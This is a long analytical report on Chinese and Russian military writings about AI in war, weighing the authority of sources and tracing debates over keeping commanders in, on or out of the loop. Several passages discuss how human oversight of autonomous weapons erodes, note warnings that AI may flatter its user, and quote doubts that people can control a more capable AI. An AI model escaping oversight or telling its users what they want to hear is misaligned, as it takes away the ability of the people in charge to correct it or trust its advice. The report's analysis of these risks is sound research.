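# Chinese and Russian military writings on AI reliability and human control

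## Who publishes these texts and how much authority they have

The armed forces of China and Russia both publish a large professional literature on military artificial intelligence (AI). Officers, military scientists and newspaper editors discuss what AI can do in war, how it fails, how to test it, and whether a person must make the decision to use force. Most of the Chinese writing comes from institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Most of the Russian writing appears in military journals, the best known of which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

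Much of this literature is cautious about military AI, even though both states are seeking to acquire it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects the worries of Chinese experts, several of whom doubt that the PLA can develop trustworthy AI and find its testing too weak. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's requests for proposals, which seek, among other things, decision-support systems (software that sorts information and proposes options to a commander) for choosing targets. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, found that Russian military scholars were pointing to the normative and ethical risks of AI in combat from the early 2020s, just as the state was making AI a priority of its arms programme for 2027–2033.

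Outsiders cannot observe PLA weapons trials or work inside Russian command posts, so they rely on published texts to judge what both militaries do. Some of these texts are close to orders, while others are one colonel's opinion. The term "doctrine" causes the most confusion. Here it means an official statement of how a force is to fight. Very little of what either country publishes on military AI is doctrine in this sense, and most of it is professional debate.

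### The Chinese sources, from the top down

The military strategic guidelines rank highest. The Central Military Commission sets them, and they shape how the PLA develops, plans and positions its forces. The Commission has not made them public in recent years, so foreign analysts rely on indirect evidence. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, inferred one revision from a remark in a textbook's postscript.

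The guidelines name the prevailing "form of warfare", an officially sanctioned term in China. According to Puranen and Kukkola, that form is still "informatized" warfare, in which each side uses sensors, networks and precision weapons and tries to paralyse the other's system. The PLA expects "intelligentized" warfare, centred on AI, to follow. The term is loosely defined. Wuthnow includes robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons in intelligentization as well as AI. CSET notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and considers the vagueness deliberate. Two officers who both write that intelligentized warfare requires some reform may therefore be describing quite different kinds of war.

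Defence white papers give the Chinese government's stated collective view and are written partly for foreigners. In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, Mattis (2015) advises reading them for terms, concepts and policies, but never for what forces the PLA has, on the principle that "useful propaganda must contain truth". The 2015 and 2019 white papers mention AI only briefly, as part of a trend the PLA should not overlook, and China has published no strategic document devoted to the military use of AI.

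Strategy textbooks rank below the white papers, and the most important is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which two institutions have published in competing versions. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest research institute, issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The PLA's National Defence University issued its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. The university trains commanders from senior colonel upwards, and earlier editions have been on its curriculum. *In Their Own Words*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, calls the 2020 edition a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. Wuthnow more cautiously describes the textbooks as doctrinal teaching materials, "not 'doctrine' per se", though he says the writers probably had access to the unpublished guidelines and drew on them. His description fits the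 evidence better, because a textbook shows what senior officers are supposed to learn, but they are not under orders to follow it.

A textbook has more authority than a book by individuals. Mattis uses *Unrestricted Warfare* as an example. Two colonels wrote it as their own thoughts on future war, though foreigners often quote it as a Chinese master plan. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote the *Science of Military Strategy* he compares it with, and they coordinated the text with the relevant PLA departments.

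*China Military Science*, the journal linked to the Academy, is the leading forum for signed theoretical articles. An article's authority depends as much on its author's post as on the journal. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett 2016), a study of Chinese writing on how crises escalate, drew on two articles that should therefore be given different weight: a 2014 article in the journal by a lieutenant general who was then deputy commander of a military region, and a 2010 article by three authors at an army command academy.

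*PLA Daily* (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. According to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), it is part of the military's political work system, military rules govern its journalists' promotion, and no outside board or regulator can overrule the military authorities. In December 2025 Xi wrote to the paper to remind it that it belongs to the Party and serves the military. Official material calls for a subscription in every squad. The paper's Military Forum page carries signed essays on future war, including many of its essays on AI. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found that the paper ran one or two articles a month on AI in targeting, and that their writers included both members of an air defence brigade and staff of the National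 Defence University. An essay on this page therefore has wide reach and political clearance, but its technical authority depends on who wrote it.

The newspapers of the individual services, such as the navy's *People's Navy*, rank lower because each represents a single service. Articles in academic and engineering journals have the least authority and bind nobody. Wang and colleagues concede that they could not establish the relative importance of the articles they read.

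In this literature, though, the most authoritative texts are often not the closest to practice. In an earlier study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, CSET argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI development actually goes and that sceptics can dismiss them as "cheap talk". It instead read the officers, defence engineers and academics who work on the technology day to day. An engineer's paper on why a classifier fails on poor radar data may be better evidence of the state of Chinese AI than a white paper, but it doesn't show whether anyone in command has read it.

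### What an editor's approval is worth

Kaufman and Hartnett judge the authority of a PLA text by the author's institution, the publisher, and whether a higher authority reviewed it. If a text was reviewed, they infer that it agrees with the reviewing institution's views. An article that came out of an official research plan has presumably been reviewed in this way.

Publication does not mean that the PLA has adopted an idea. Kaufman and Hartnett say they do not know whether the ideas they found, even the mainstream ones, had entered the PLA's operational doctrine. China Brief's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* adds that a given author may be out of step with the institution, or may describe something that the PLA lacks the equipment to do. When *PLA Daily* runs an essay on AI, its editors have judged the argument fit for soldiers to read, but publication is not an order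 to act on it.

Officially approved articles can contradict each other. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles that Chinese Party, government and PLA outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command of autonomous systems. A minority expected machines to eventually replace humans completely, because war would become too fast and complex. Official editors approved both forecasts, so publication in these outlets does not show that a view is policy.

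### The Russian sources

Russia publishes doctrine in at least some fields. The clearest example is its nuclear doctrine, which had major updates in 2020 and 2024. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) judges that both versions probably originated in the Ministry of Defence, in units under the General Staff. When the 2020 text appeared, a major general explained it in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the ministry's newspaper. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a concept document that the ministry adopted in 2022.

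The Max Planck Digital Library describes *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought") as the most authoritative journal of military theory in the Soviet Union and in Russia since. It was founded in 1918, took its present name in 1937, and is published under the Ministry of Defence, directly subordinate to the General Staff. During the Cold War its covers were stamped for generals, admirals and officers only, and it stayed classified until 1989. Anyone can now read it, which presumably affects what its contributors write. The General Staff also plays a large part in drafting doctrine, so an article in *Voennaya Mysl* may be an early sign of official thinking, but it may equally present a position that is later rejected.

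Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, which publishes the journal *Vestnik* ("Bulletin"), has nearly the same name as a Chinese academy. Its meetings can matter more than its articles. In March 2019 Valery Gerasimov, Chief of the General Staff, presented a report there on the development of military strategy. Stefanovich (2019), in *What to Make of General Gerasimov's Latest 'Doctrine'*, considered the report crucial for understanding the views of Gerasimov and his team, even in a version adapted for the general public, but refused to call it a second "Gerasimov Doctrine". The first was a foreign misreading, and Kofman calls it mythical in *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*. An article by a colonel at a research institute has less authority than Gerasimov's report, so it is certainly not doctrine either.

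*Izvestiya RARAN*, the journal of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, and *Arsenal Otechestva* ("Arsenal of the Fatherland"), an armaments magazine, have also published articles on AI. The *Izvestiya RARAN* article, from 2023, covers the need to assess the risks of AI technologies. Puranen and Kukkola use both periodicals alongside *Voennaya Mysl* and the *Vestnik* without ranking them. Their exact standing with the ministry is hard to determine, so it makes sense to judge an article by its author. The 2021 article on military AI in *Arsenal Otechestva* deserves attention because it is by Vasily Burenok, whom Puranen and Kukkola call the leading Russian theorist of the subject.

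Puranen and Kukkola also give a reason not to infer Russian plans from Russian journals. Through the 2010s, many theorists argued that information and other indirect means were displacing armed struggle, while the armed forces kept planning and developing weapons for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence.

### In, on and out of the loop

Chinese and Russian writers, and their foreign readers, describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. For example, software on a drone patrolling a road might mark a shape as an enemy armoured vehicle.

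With a human *in the loop*, the drone sends the image to an operator and fires only if it receives approval, so it does not fire if the radio link fails. With a human *on the loop*, the drone notifies the operator that it will strike in twenty seconds, and it strikes unless it receives a cancellation. With the human *out of the loop*, the drone attacks and nobody can intervene in time.

The categories are less distinct than they look. A supervised drone becomes unsupervised if an enemy jams its link, unless its designers made it break off when it loses contact. An operator who watches thirty drones for two seconds each is hardly supervising them. Even an operator in the loop sees only what the drone sends, and may approve a mistake. The meaning of human control also depends on which decision a writer has in mind. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most Chinese authors keep humans in command,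 especially at the strategic level, but leave them only limited control of machines at the tactical level. An author could therefore truthfully write that humans remain in command if a general ordered the patrol, chose the road and defined the permitted targets, even if no one looked at the vehicle before the missile hit it.

The same drone illustrates the difference between reliability, controllability and legal responsibility, which military writers often conflate. Reliability is how well the drone does its task in the conditions it will actually meet, and a single accuracy figure is rarely enough to establish it. If the software recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for them, then on a road with 20 armoured vehicles and 980 trucks it will flag 19 armoured vehicles and 49 trucks, so nearly three-quarters of its "targets" will be civilian.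 Controllability is whether people can stop or redirect the drone and whether it stays within the limits they set. A drone can obey every command and still identify targets badly, or hit targets accurately but have no abort function. Legal responsibility is about who answers for strikes on the 49 trucks. A rule that the commander is always responsible may make commanders more careful, but it does not change the software's error rate. An author who insists that a human must bear responsibility is not necessarily saying that a human will approve each strike.

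### Three checks for reading any of these texts

Kaufman and Hartnett found that very few of their Chinese texts named the PLA. The writers set out principles for militaries in general, and foreign readers have to assume that they apply the same logic to China's own forces. Much of the Chinese writing on AI is about the United States, which the writers regard as the front-runner. A warning about unreliable autonomous weapons may therefore be a criticism of American programmes, an admission about Chinese ones, or both, and the reader has to look for a sentence that shows which is meant.

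How much a text reveals about current practice depends on whether its author is describing, recommending or forecasting. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, two Chinese authors whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, forecast that small swarms will fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s, and that general AI will command whole formations at some undefined later date. It would be a mistake to quote this as a plan. Wang and colleagues found reports from several Chinese regions of units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or make many machines fight together. Recommendations are harder to interpret. An officer who writes that the PLA must strengthen testing has not described any test, but probably thinks the current testing is inadequate.

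Chinese critics of military AI publish through editors whose job includes keeping opinion politically correct. Wang and colleagues expect newspapers to follow the Party's positions more closely than journals do and to leave out awkward weaknesses. An admission of weakness in *PLA Daily* therefore carries some weight, because its editors had reasons to cut it. A missing topic is much weaker evidence. The same researchers found little on escalation or on AI acting beyond human control, and could not tell whether PLA authors were uninterested, confined such topics to classified or internal journals, or left them to civilian specialists. Russian writers dispute terms and theories more openly, and one described the war in Ukraine as contradicting earlier theoretical assumptions, but these debates fall short of a public account of which weapons failed and who approved them.

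## What Chinese strategy textbooks and academy journals say about machines and commanders

The *Science of Military Strategy* is the obvious source for a senior Chinese view of who should decide when machines do the fighting, but foreign analysts sometimes confuse its two publishers. The Academy of Military Science produced the 2013 edition and the National Defence University produced the 2020 edition. Puranen and Kukkola attribute both to the University. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, and Wuthnow, in a list of editions in China Brief, correctly attribute the 2013 edition to the Academy.

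Because of this error, a reader who finds much more about AI in the 2020 book than in the 2013 one may conclude that the PLA has changed its views, when part of the difference comes from the books' having been written at two schools with different staffs. Wuthnow avoided the problem by comparing the university's 2020 revision with its 2017 revision.

### What the 2020 textbook adds

Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then the university's deputy commandant, led the drafting team for both revisions. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team combined them into a single text. The 2020 postscript says the team revised the book partly because warfare is shifting from informatization to intelligentization. A new section on the features of "informationized local wars" notes the rapid growth of military intelligentization, and most of the chapters on the individual services now list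 intelligentization as a requirement for future forces. The navy chapter discussed mechanized and informatized systems in the 2017 edition, but calls for "intelligentized equipment" in the 2020 edition. A new logistics chapter includes unmanned support.

According to Puranen and Kukkola, the book also traces American use of drones since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and puts the drones' share at a third of all US strikes. It presents AI as a chance for China to "leap" from a trailing position to a leading one, a hope many Chinese scholars share.

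Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 edition as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This is too strong, because the passage Wuthnow quotes describes intelligentized features appearing within informatized wars, and he found no fundamental rethinking of strategy. Mayer also claims that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not as a reason to delegate. That would fit the Party's insistence on absolute leadership of the armed forces, but Mayer supports the claim by citing the American scholar Taylor Fravel, not any passage of the textbook.

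Wuthnow's account of the changes includes no rule on who must approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. Such a rule would probably appear in a text on campaigns or tactics, but the PLA's published texts on those subjects are old. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest *Science of Campaigns* dated from 2006. The China Aerospace Studies Institute produced the English version of the 2020 textbook with an automated translation engine, so a single word in it, such as "decide" or "control", is weak evidence for an argument. It is also unclear how far officers absorb the book. *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, the institute's comparison of the two revisions, concludes that the textbook's influence on PLA leaders is "almost impossible to gauge".

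### How much authority to hand over

PLA contacts have suggested to foreign researchers that the university may now deal with strategy while the Academy concentrates on lower levels of war. In April 2019, Academy researchers Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun published in *PLA Daily* the most precise proposal that Iida found for dividing decisions between people and machines. They treated tactics, campaigns and strategy separately.

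At the tactical level, they wanted machines to take the central role. They observed that armed forces were already transferring the authority to choose targets and permit attacks to machines, and argued that air defence, missile defence and network defence systems should have command authority because people react too slowly. They made exceptions for politically sensitive actions, special objectives and complex environments, where a person should command directly. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the planning, task assignment, target selection and resource allocation. At the strategic level, they kept AI in a supporting role. They wanted people to decide when fighting starts and ends and to control any weapon capable of mass casualties, however quickly the technology improved.

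This proposal takes people out of the loop for some tactical decisions and keeps them in the loop for strategic ones. Proponents could accurately defend it as human command, though critics could also accurately describe it as permission for machines to kill without approval. The argument for giving machines this authority rests on reaction time, and Iida reports no minimum accuracy that a system would have to reach first.

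Li Minghai, of the National Defence University's National Security College, had taken a more radical position in the same newspaper three months earlier. He described three kinds of "intelligentized decision". In the first, people make the decisions that require creativity while machines process the data. In the second, a "cloud brain" connects scattered units, gathers their information and becomes central to command and control. In the third, which depends on further advances in neural networks, AI acquires deeper self-awareness and makes strategic decisions without human involvement. Yuan and colleagues rule out the third kind. The deputy director of Li's college helped draft the 2020 textbook, so a scholar's affiliation with a prestigious institution is a poor guide to the institution's position.

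Individual writers also take both sides. On 14 January 2020, Yang Wenzhe, Xu Chunlei and a third author published an essay on what will stay the same in intelligentized warfare. Iida lists it among the writings that stress the human role. A week later, Yang and Xu published another essay, with a different co-author, on what will change. It argued that command systems, until now an external tool of the commander's brain, will become an extension of it, and that people and machines will form a joint "command brain". Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao likewise expected the relationship between people and machines to change from master and servant to partners.

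These essays belong to a debate that was still unsettled when Iida reviewed it. He found a firmly rooted view that people should have the final say at high levels of command, but some authors wanted AI to be used there too as it improved, and there was no consensus. Chinese writers had not yet settled on a term for joint decisions by people and machines. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of 52 articles, comes closest to counting opinions. The majority it found for human command should be treated with some caution, because 69 per cent of the articles came from *PLA Daily*. Lim writes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that the newspaper has long assured its readers that AI cannot replace commanders. Academy of Military Science authors wrote more than a quarter of the sample. The survey is therefore a better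 guide to what the PLA's editors were printing up to the end of 2020 than to what its researchers privately expected.

### Hu and Sun's three phases

In a 2021 book on intelligentized warfare, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng made the most explicit forecast of human withdrawal, dividing it into three phases. In the "germinating" phase, which they expected to peak by 2030, AI takes on routine tasks such as intelligence analysis. In the "developed" phase, around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms fight with less and less involvement from their human commanders. In the "mature" phase, at a distant, unspecified date, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, takes charge of whole formations and independently designs and conducts operations.

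The dates are Hu and Sun's own. Official PLA and Party sources place the present at the very start of intelligentization and give no date for its completion. Hu and Sun also wrote before large language models came into general use, so the order of their phases deserves more attention than the years. Interest in general AI has since reached *PLA Daily*, which in January 2025 published an essay on the subject by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University's College of Joint Operations. A reader's translation is titled *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*.

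The reasons for expecting people to withdraw are mostly practical. An unmanned aircraft needs no pressurised cockpit, can turn harder than a pilot could survive, and doesn't get tired or frightened. Its operator is cheaper to train than a pilot, and a fully autonomous aircraft has no operator to train, since engineers can copy the software from one machine to the next. Chinese writers therefore expect a gradual sequence. Machines first work beside people and under their supervision, like the drones that several air forces are developing to accompany a piloted fighter. People then move to the rear and command the machines that do the fighting. Fully autonomous drones come next, and finally swarms. Cost and performance justify each step, so no general has to decide to remove people at any point.

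### The 2026 articles in *China Military Science*

In August 2026, a month after Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology, *China Military Science* published two articles on command. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote one of them. *Chinese Military Confirm the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Syzov, 2026) reports that Zhu wants the PLA to collect battle data on a huge scale and use it to display the situation in real time. He then wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu expects the PLA to outpace an opponent in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare, and argues that fairly small investments in new technology can bring relatively large strategic advantages.

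A group from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other article. They urge the PLA to strengthen joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

The evidence doesn't support treating the two articles as rival positions, one for automation and one for partnership, because some of the second article's authors work at the university that Zhu runs, and Zhu also writes of the PLA working with machines. The coverage does not make clear whether his "automated decisions" include firing a missile or only tasks such as choosing a radio frequency and rerouting a supply truck. Syzov wrote in Ukrainian, and his article appears to be a translation of a Bloomberg report, so Zhu's Chinese has passed through at least two translations on its way back into English. The coverage does establish that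 the head of a PLA university has recommended automating at least some command decisions in the PLA's leading theoretical journal. His rank and the journal's standing give this more weight than Hu and Sun's book, but it is still a recommendation.

### People design, machines execute

Chinese writers often reconcile human dominance with human withdrawal from the battlefield by dividing the work between people and machines. People in the rear design, manage and command the force, and machines at the front carry out the operation. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's Army Academy of Armored Forces, calls people the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Li Fenglei, a researcher at a state aerospace company, assigns strategy and the command of campaigns to people and tactics to machines. If this division holds, people can leave the battlefield and still control it.

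Setting the rules for firing in advance works reasonably well in some cases. Suppose a ship's radar detects missiles 30 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second. The crew has thirty seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to examine a track and approve a shot, the crew can approve only three shots, and a salvo of twenty will sink the ship. Officers can instead define beforehand the area, speed and direction of approach that mark an object as a missile, choose when to switch the system on, and let it fire. They still exercise real judgement, but they do so earlier. This works because hardly anything harmless flies low over the sea towards a warship at that speed, so a rule written in advance can distinguish missiles from harmless objects.

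Yuan and colleagues make an exception for politically sensitive actions and complex environments, where they want a person to take direct command. If officers know before the battle that the exception applies, they can leave the automatic mode off. If the situation changes during the battle, for instance because a third country's aircraft enters the area, somebody has to notice. When the machine acts faster than people can follow, its software has to detect the exception and hand over control early enough for an officer to act. Human control would then depend on the software detecting situations it can't handle, which machines are often bad at.

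Planning raises a different difficulty because the machine also begins to take over the design. In a 2023 *PLA Daily* article that Puranen and Kukkola cite, Nie X. describes a commander who sets only broad objectives and receives a range of plans to choose from and develop. This commander still makes the choice, but can't choose a plan the software never generated and may not know what it left out. The algorithms Zhu describes would go further and produce the optimal plan. In Hu and Sun's last phase, the general AI designs the operation outright, so by their forecast the division of labour is temporary.

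A planning staff has an advantage over an air defence crew because checking a plan usually takes less time than making one. If software reduces six hours of staff work to ten minutes, a commander could spend two hours examining the result and still finish early. It is doubtful that anyone would use the time this way. Dong Jianmin argues in the newspaper *China National Defense Daily* that decisions which rely on the commander alone come too late to be useful. Much of the Chinese literature also holds that victory depends on completing the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster than the enemy. On that view, two hours of review would give the opponent time to act first. The main argument for using machines is that people are too slow, and this argument also applies to people checking the machine's work.

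The principle of human dominance could be compatible with AI-enabled command if it refers to the top leadership. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, raises the possibility that if corruption persists among senior officers, the PLA's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal subordinates. Loyalty is also a concern in the 2020 textbook, which added a section on the Party's political work in wartime that covers enemy attempts to incite defections. Under AI-enabled command, the top leadership would stay firmly in charge, while the colonels and generals who now interpret its orders, and sometimes question them, would matter less. That is consistent with most of what Chinese authors write about human command, but it would also remove many of the people best placed to notice a mistake. The paper presents such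 a shift only as a possibility, and lists unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people as serious obstacles.

### Would robotic wars stay small?

Pang Hongliang, also of the National Defence University, argued in 2018 that a war between robots would be easier to limit. Pang conceded that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force by making it politically easier and less expensive to fight. Great powers with many such weapons would use them more often against weaker opponents, and limited wars between great powers might become possible. But Pang thought these wars could stay limited, because governments find it easier to manage escalation when they lose machines rather than people. The fighting would take place at sea or in deserts, far from towns, and few people would die.

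Pang's argument has some merit, since a government that has lost forty drones faces less pressure for revenge than one that has lost forty pilots. But the argument has robots making limited wars both less likely to escalate and more common, so the overall risk depends on which effect is larger. In a hypothetical case, one limited war between great powers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a general war. If robots reduce this to 2 per cent but make limited wars four times as frequent, the overall risk rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. Pang's optimism holds only if robots make each war safer by a larger factor than they make wars more common, and nobody has shown that they would.

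Pang's choice of an empty battlefield is also doubtful. China's current strategic guidelines focus the PLA on Taiwan and the South China Sea. Parts of the South China Sea fit Pang's description, but Taiwan is densely populated, and a war for control of it could hardly avoid towns.

Some of the writers in the CNA survey agree with Pang that cheap robots make war more likely, and some add that AI will favour whoever moves first and could make pre-emptive strikes easier. CNA found no discussion among them of how such a strike might escalate. If both sides believe that striking first is an advantage, each has a reason to let its machines fire early. One system can then respond to a jamming signal, and the other to that response, with both following their designers' rules exactly. The result can be a battle that neither designer wanted, started before anyone has reviewed the first shot. NBR therefore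 treats a PLA move to AI-enabled command as an escalation risk.

Pang's limited war also requires leaders on both sides who can see what is happening and agree to stop. PLA theory makes that harder. Its approved method in informatized war is to paralyse the enemy's system by striking command posts and radars, which have people in them and are often on land. For intelligentized war, Chinese writers add operations in the "cognitive domain" to disrupt the enemy's thinking. These operations mainly target the opponent's top decision-makers, the same people who would have to keep a robotic war small.

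## PLA Daily on who makes the final decision

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often *PLA Daily* assures its readers that AI cannot replace commanders. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and searched their full text for Chinese terms on AI, command and the Party. The assurance hardly varies. The newspaper says that machines may sort sensor data, draft options and save time, but that a human commander makes the final decision and answers for it.

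### How often the assurance appears

Lim first narrowed the collection to about 57,000 articles that deal with AI, command or Party control. An article needed only one of these topics to qualify, so most of the 57,000 are probably not about AI. Even if every year had matched 2025, only about 21,000 articles would mention AI.

Lim then searched for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine, in wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". He did not sort the articles by hand or use software trained to classify them.

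| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirming articles as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

The share is only a rough guide, because its base includes every article that mentions AI or a drone. Some of these, such as a report on a quadcopter carrying food to a mountain post, have no reason to discuss who commands. Articles that link AI to command would make a better base. Lim gives no yearly figures for them but says their number roughly tripled, nearly as fast as the affirmations grew. So the newspaper published far more about AI and command in 2025 than in 2018, but an article on the subject was probably not much more likely to affirm the commander's authority.

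The counts are also small enough for errors to matter, and Lim reports no error rate for his keyword rules. If the rules wrongly counted 36 of the 153 articles in 2025 and none in 2018, the share did not rise. Similarly, if the phrase "human in the loop" became more common among Chinese officers over these years, the rules would count more affirmations in later articles even if opinions had stayed the same.

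### The reasons for keeping a commander

In a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024, the writer prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report. Under this model, commanders develop the strategy and tactics, and AI carries them out under some human oversight. The writer also favours having machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decision.

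As an adviser, AI does nothing until a person agrees, while as an executor it acts on an agreement that a person gave earlier. Suppose a commander plans to destroy an enemy artillery battalion before dawn with forty drones. If AI executes the plan, it assigns drones to guns, and it may also decide whether a shape under a camouflage net is a gun. "Some human oversight" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that an officer watches a map.

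Responsibility is the writer's most durable reason for leaving the final decision to a human, because better software would not weaken it. The writer argues that AI cannot reflect on its actions or answer for them, whereas a commander can do both. Lim cites a 2025 article that likewise holds that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. But a general could meet this requirement by ordering an attack and accepting the blame, without looking at any of the targets.

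The argument from creativity is weaker. The writer contends that commanders adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within predefined algorithmic boundaries and its responses often lack originality. This claim depends on what AI can do at a given time, and other contributors to the newspaper have already weakened it. Three weeks later, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, noted that language models fed with classical works had produced views of their own, "not without originality". Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) went further in *Grasping the Features of the Intelligentized Evolution of Combat Systems*, a *PLA Daily* essay of 12 November, writing that algorithms now approach or exceed human performance in image recognition, route planning and generating plans. If machines plan as well as people do, creativity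 is no longer a reason to reserve planning for people.

The writer's remaining reason is that AI is a "black box", whose users cannot see how it reached an answer, so a commander's final decision protects against its errors. *Seeing Through the Uncertainty of Intelligentized Command*, from November 2026, adds that AI has hidden the uncertainty of command in every link of the chain instead of removing it. Both are good reasons to want a check, but they give less reason to think that a commander can provide one, because someone who cannot see how the software reached a suggestion can compare it only with what they already know or can find out. Another *PLA Daily* article warns that the software may also tend to agree with its user, according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. If it does, its suggestion may only repeat the commander's own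 opinion, and comparing the two may not reveal an error.

The New Year's Eve article also uses missile defence as an example. The writer says that even advanced autonomous systems typically leave the final decision to an operator so that somebody is accountable. Yuan Yun and colleagues used the same example in the same newspaper in 2019 to argue the opposite.

PLA Daily was still printing the assurance on 3 December 2026. *How Command Competence Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms*, published that day, credits algorithms with calculating fast, recognizing patterns and handling huge amounts of information. It describes people as irreplaceable because they understand complex situations, judge values and bear ultimate responsibility.

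### An essay that leaves the question open

Rong and Hu are less sure that people can keep control. Hu's opinion carries some technical weight, since he held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They ask whether armed forces can give artificial general intelligence the authority to fire. Refusing would sacrifice much of the technology's deterrent effect, but agreeing would let machines with no connection to human life decide who lives and who dies. They call for deep consideration and do not answer the question.

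Rong and Hu later write that AI must remain under human control, but their reasons differ from those in the New Year's Eve article. They argue that people might misuse the technology in a moment of passion or impulse, and that AI trained by people will never be wholly free of bias. The first reason is odd because human control does little to prevent human misuse, since an officer who orders a strike in anger is already in the loop. They also repeat a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and they ask whether people could truly control a powerful AI. So they call for human control but doubt that anyone can achieve it.

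The essay appeared in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang urges readers to approach the future with an open mind. *PLA Daily* therefore publishes authorised speculation as well as authorised answers.

### Final adjudicators who may be out of the loop

In their November 2026 essay, Sheng, Liang and Song propose delegating much decision-making to machines while still affirming human authority. They argue that the traditional chain of command, in which orders pass down level by level from a central point, is too slow for intelligentized war. Commanders should instead do their work earlier, by designing rules. Under common rules of engagement, limits of authority and procedures for cooperation, a mass of "micro-decision centres" would each sense, judge, decide and act for itself.

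Sheng and colleagues write that people move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and may eventually leave it. They describe the person's new role as "rule designer and final adjudicator", and leave strategic judgement, risk control and ethical choices to people.

It is hard to see what the final adjudicator would decide. If a micro-decision centre with no people in the loop misidentifies a fishing boat, it will have sunk the boat before anyone can object. An officer can write a better rule beforehand or hold an inquiry afterwards, and both are worth doing, but neither is a final decision about whether to sink the boat. The same essay also calls for algorithms that keep learning during the war, so officers would be setting limits in peacetime for a system that may later behave differently.

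The authors see some of the danger. They expect the last stage to be a contest between autonomy and control, and argue that as machines become more autonomous, people will need to constrain and supervise them more. They want stability tests before a system enters service, and points in the decision chain where a person reviews the output. They also want the system to pass a matter to a person automatically when its confidence is low. This would help in those cases, but not when the system is confidently wrong. The essay ends by calling for clear final human control and for international red lines on military AI.

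### What the counts miss

Lim's collection stops in June 2026, so it does not contain this essay. His rules would probably have counted the essay as affirming the commander, because it calls people the final adjudicators and contains the phrase "in the loop", although it treats that as a stage to move beyond. A reader could fairly use the essay as evidence for human control or for its gradual abandonment, but the keyword count can record only the first.

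The rules also count a writer who wants a person to approve every missile the same as one who wants a person only to start and end the war. They don't record whether the assurance is an article's main argument or one sentence near the end of a long article praising speed. Lim acknowledges most of these limits. He treats the figures as a record of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways, and advises against taking them as a close interpretation of each article.

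Lim is less careful when he writes that PLA Daily insists on the commander's final authority "whenever" it addresses the subject. The 2019 articles by Yuan and colleagues and by Li Minghai, which fall well within the period he covers, contradict this by giving machines tactical and eventually strategic decisions. There may be only a few such articles, but Lim publishes no count of them to compare with the 153.

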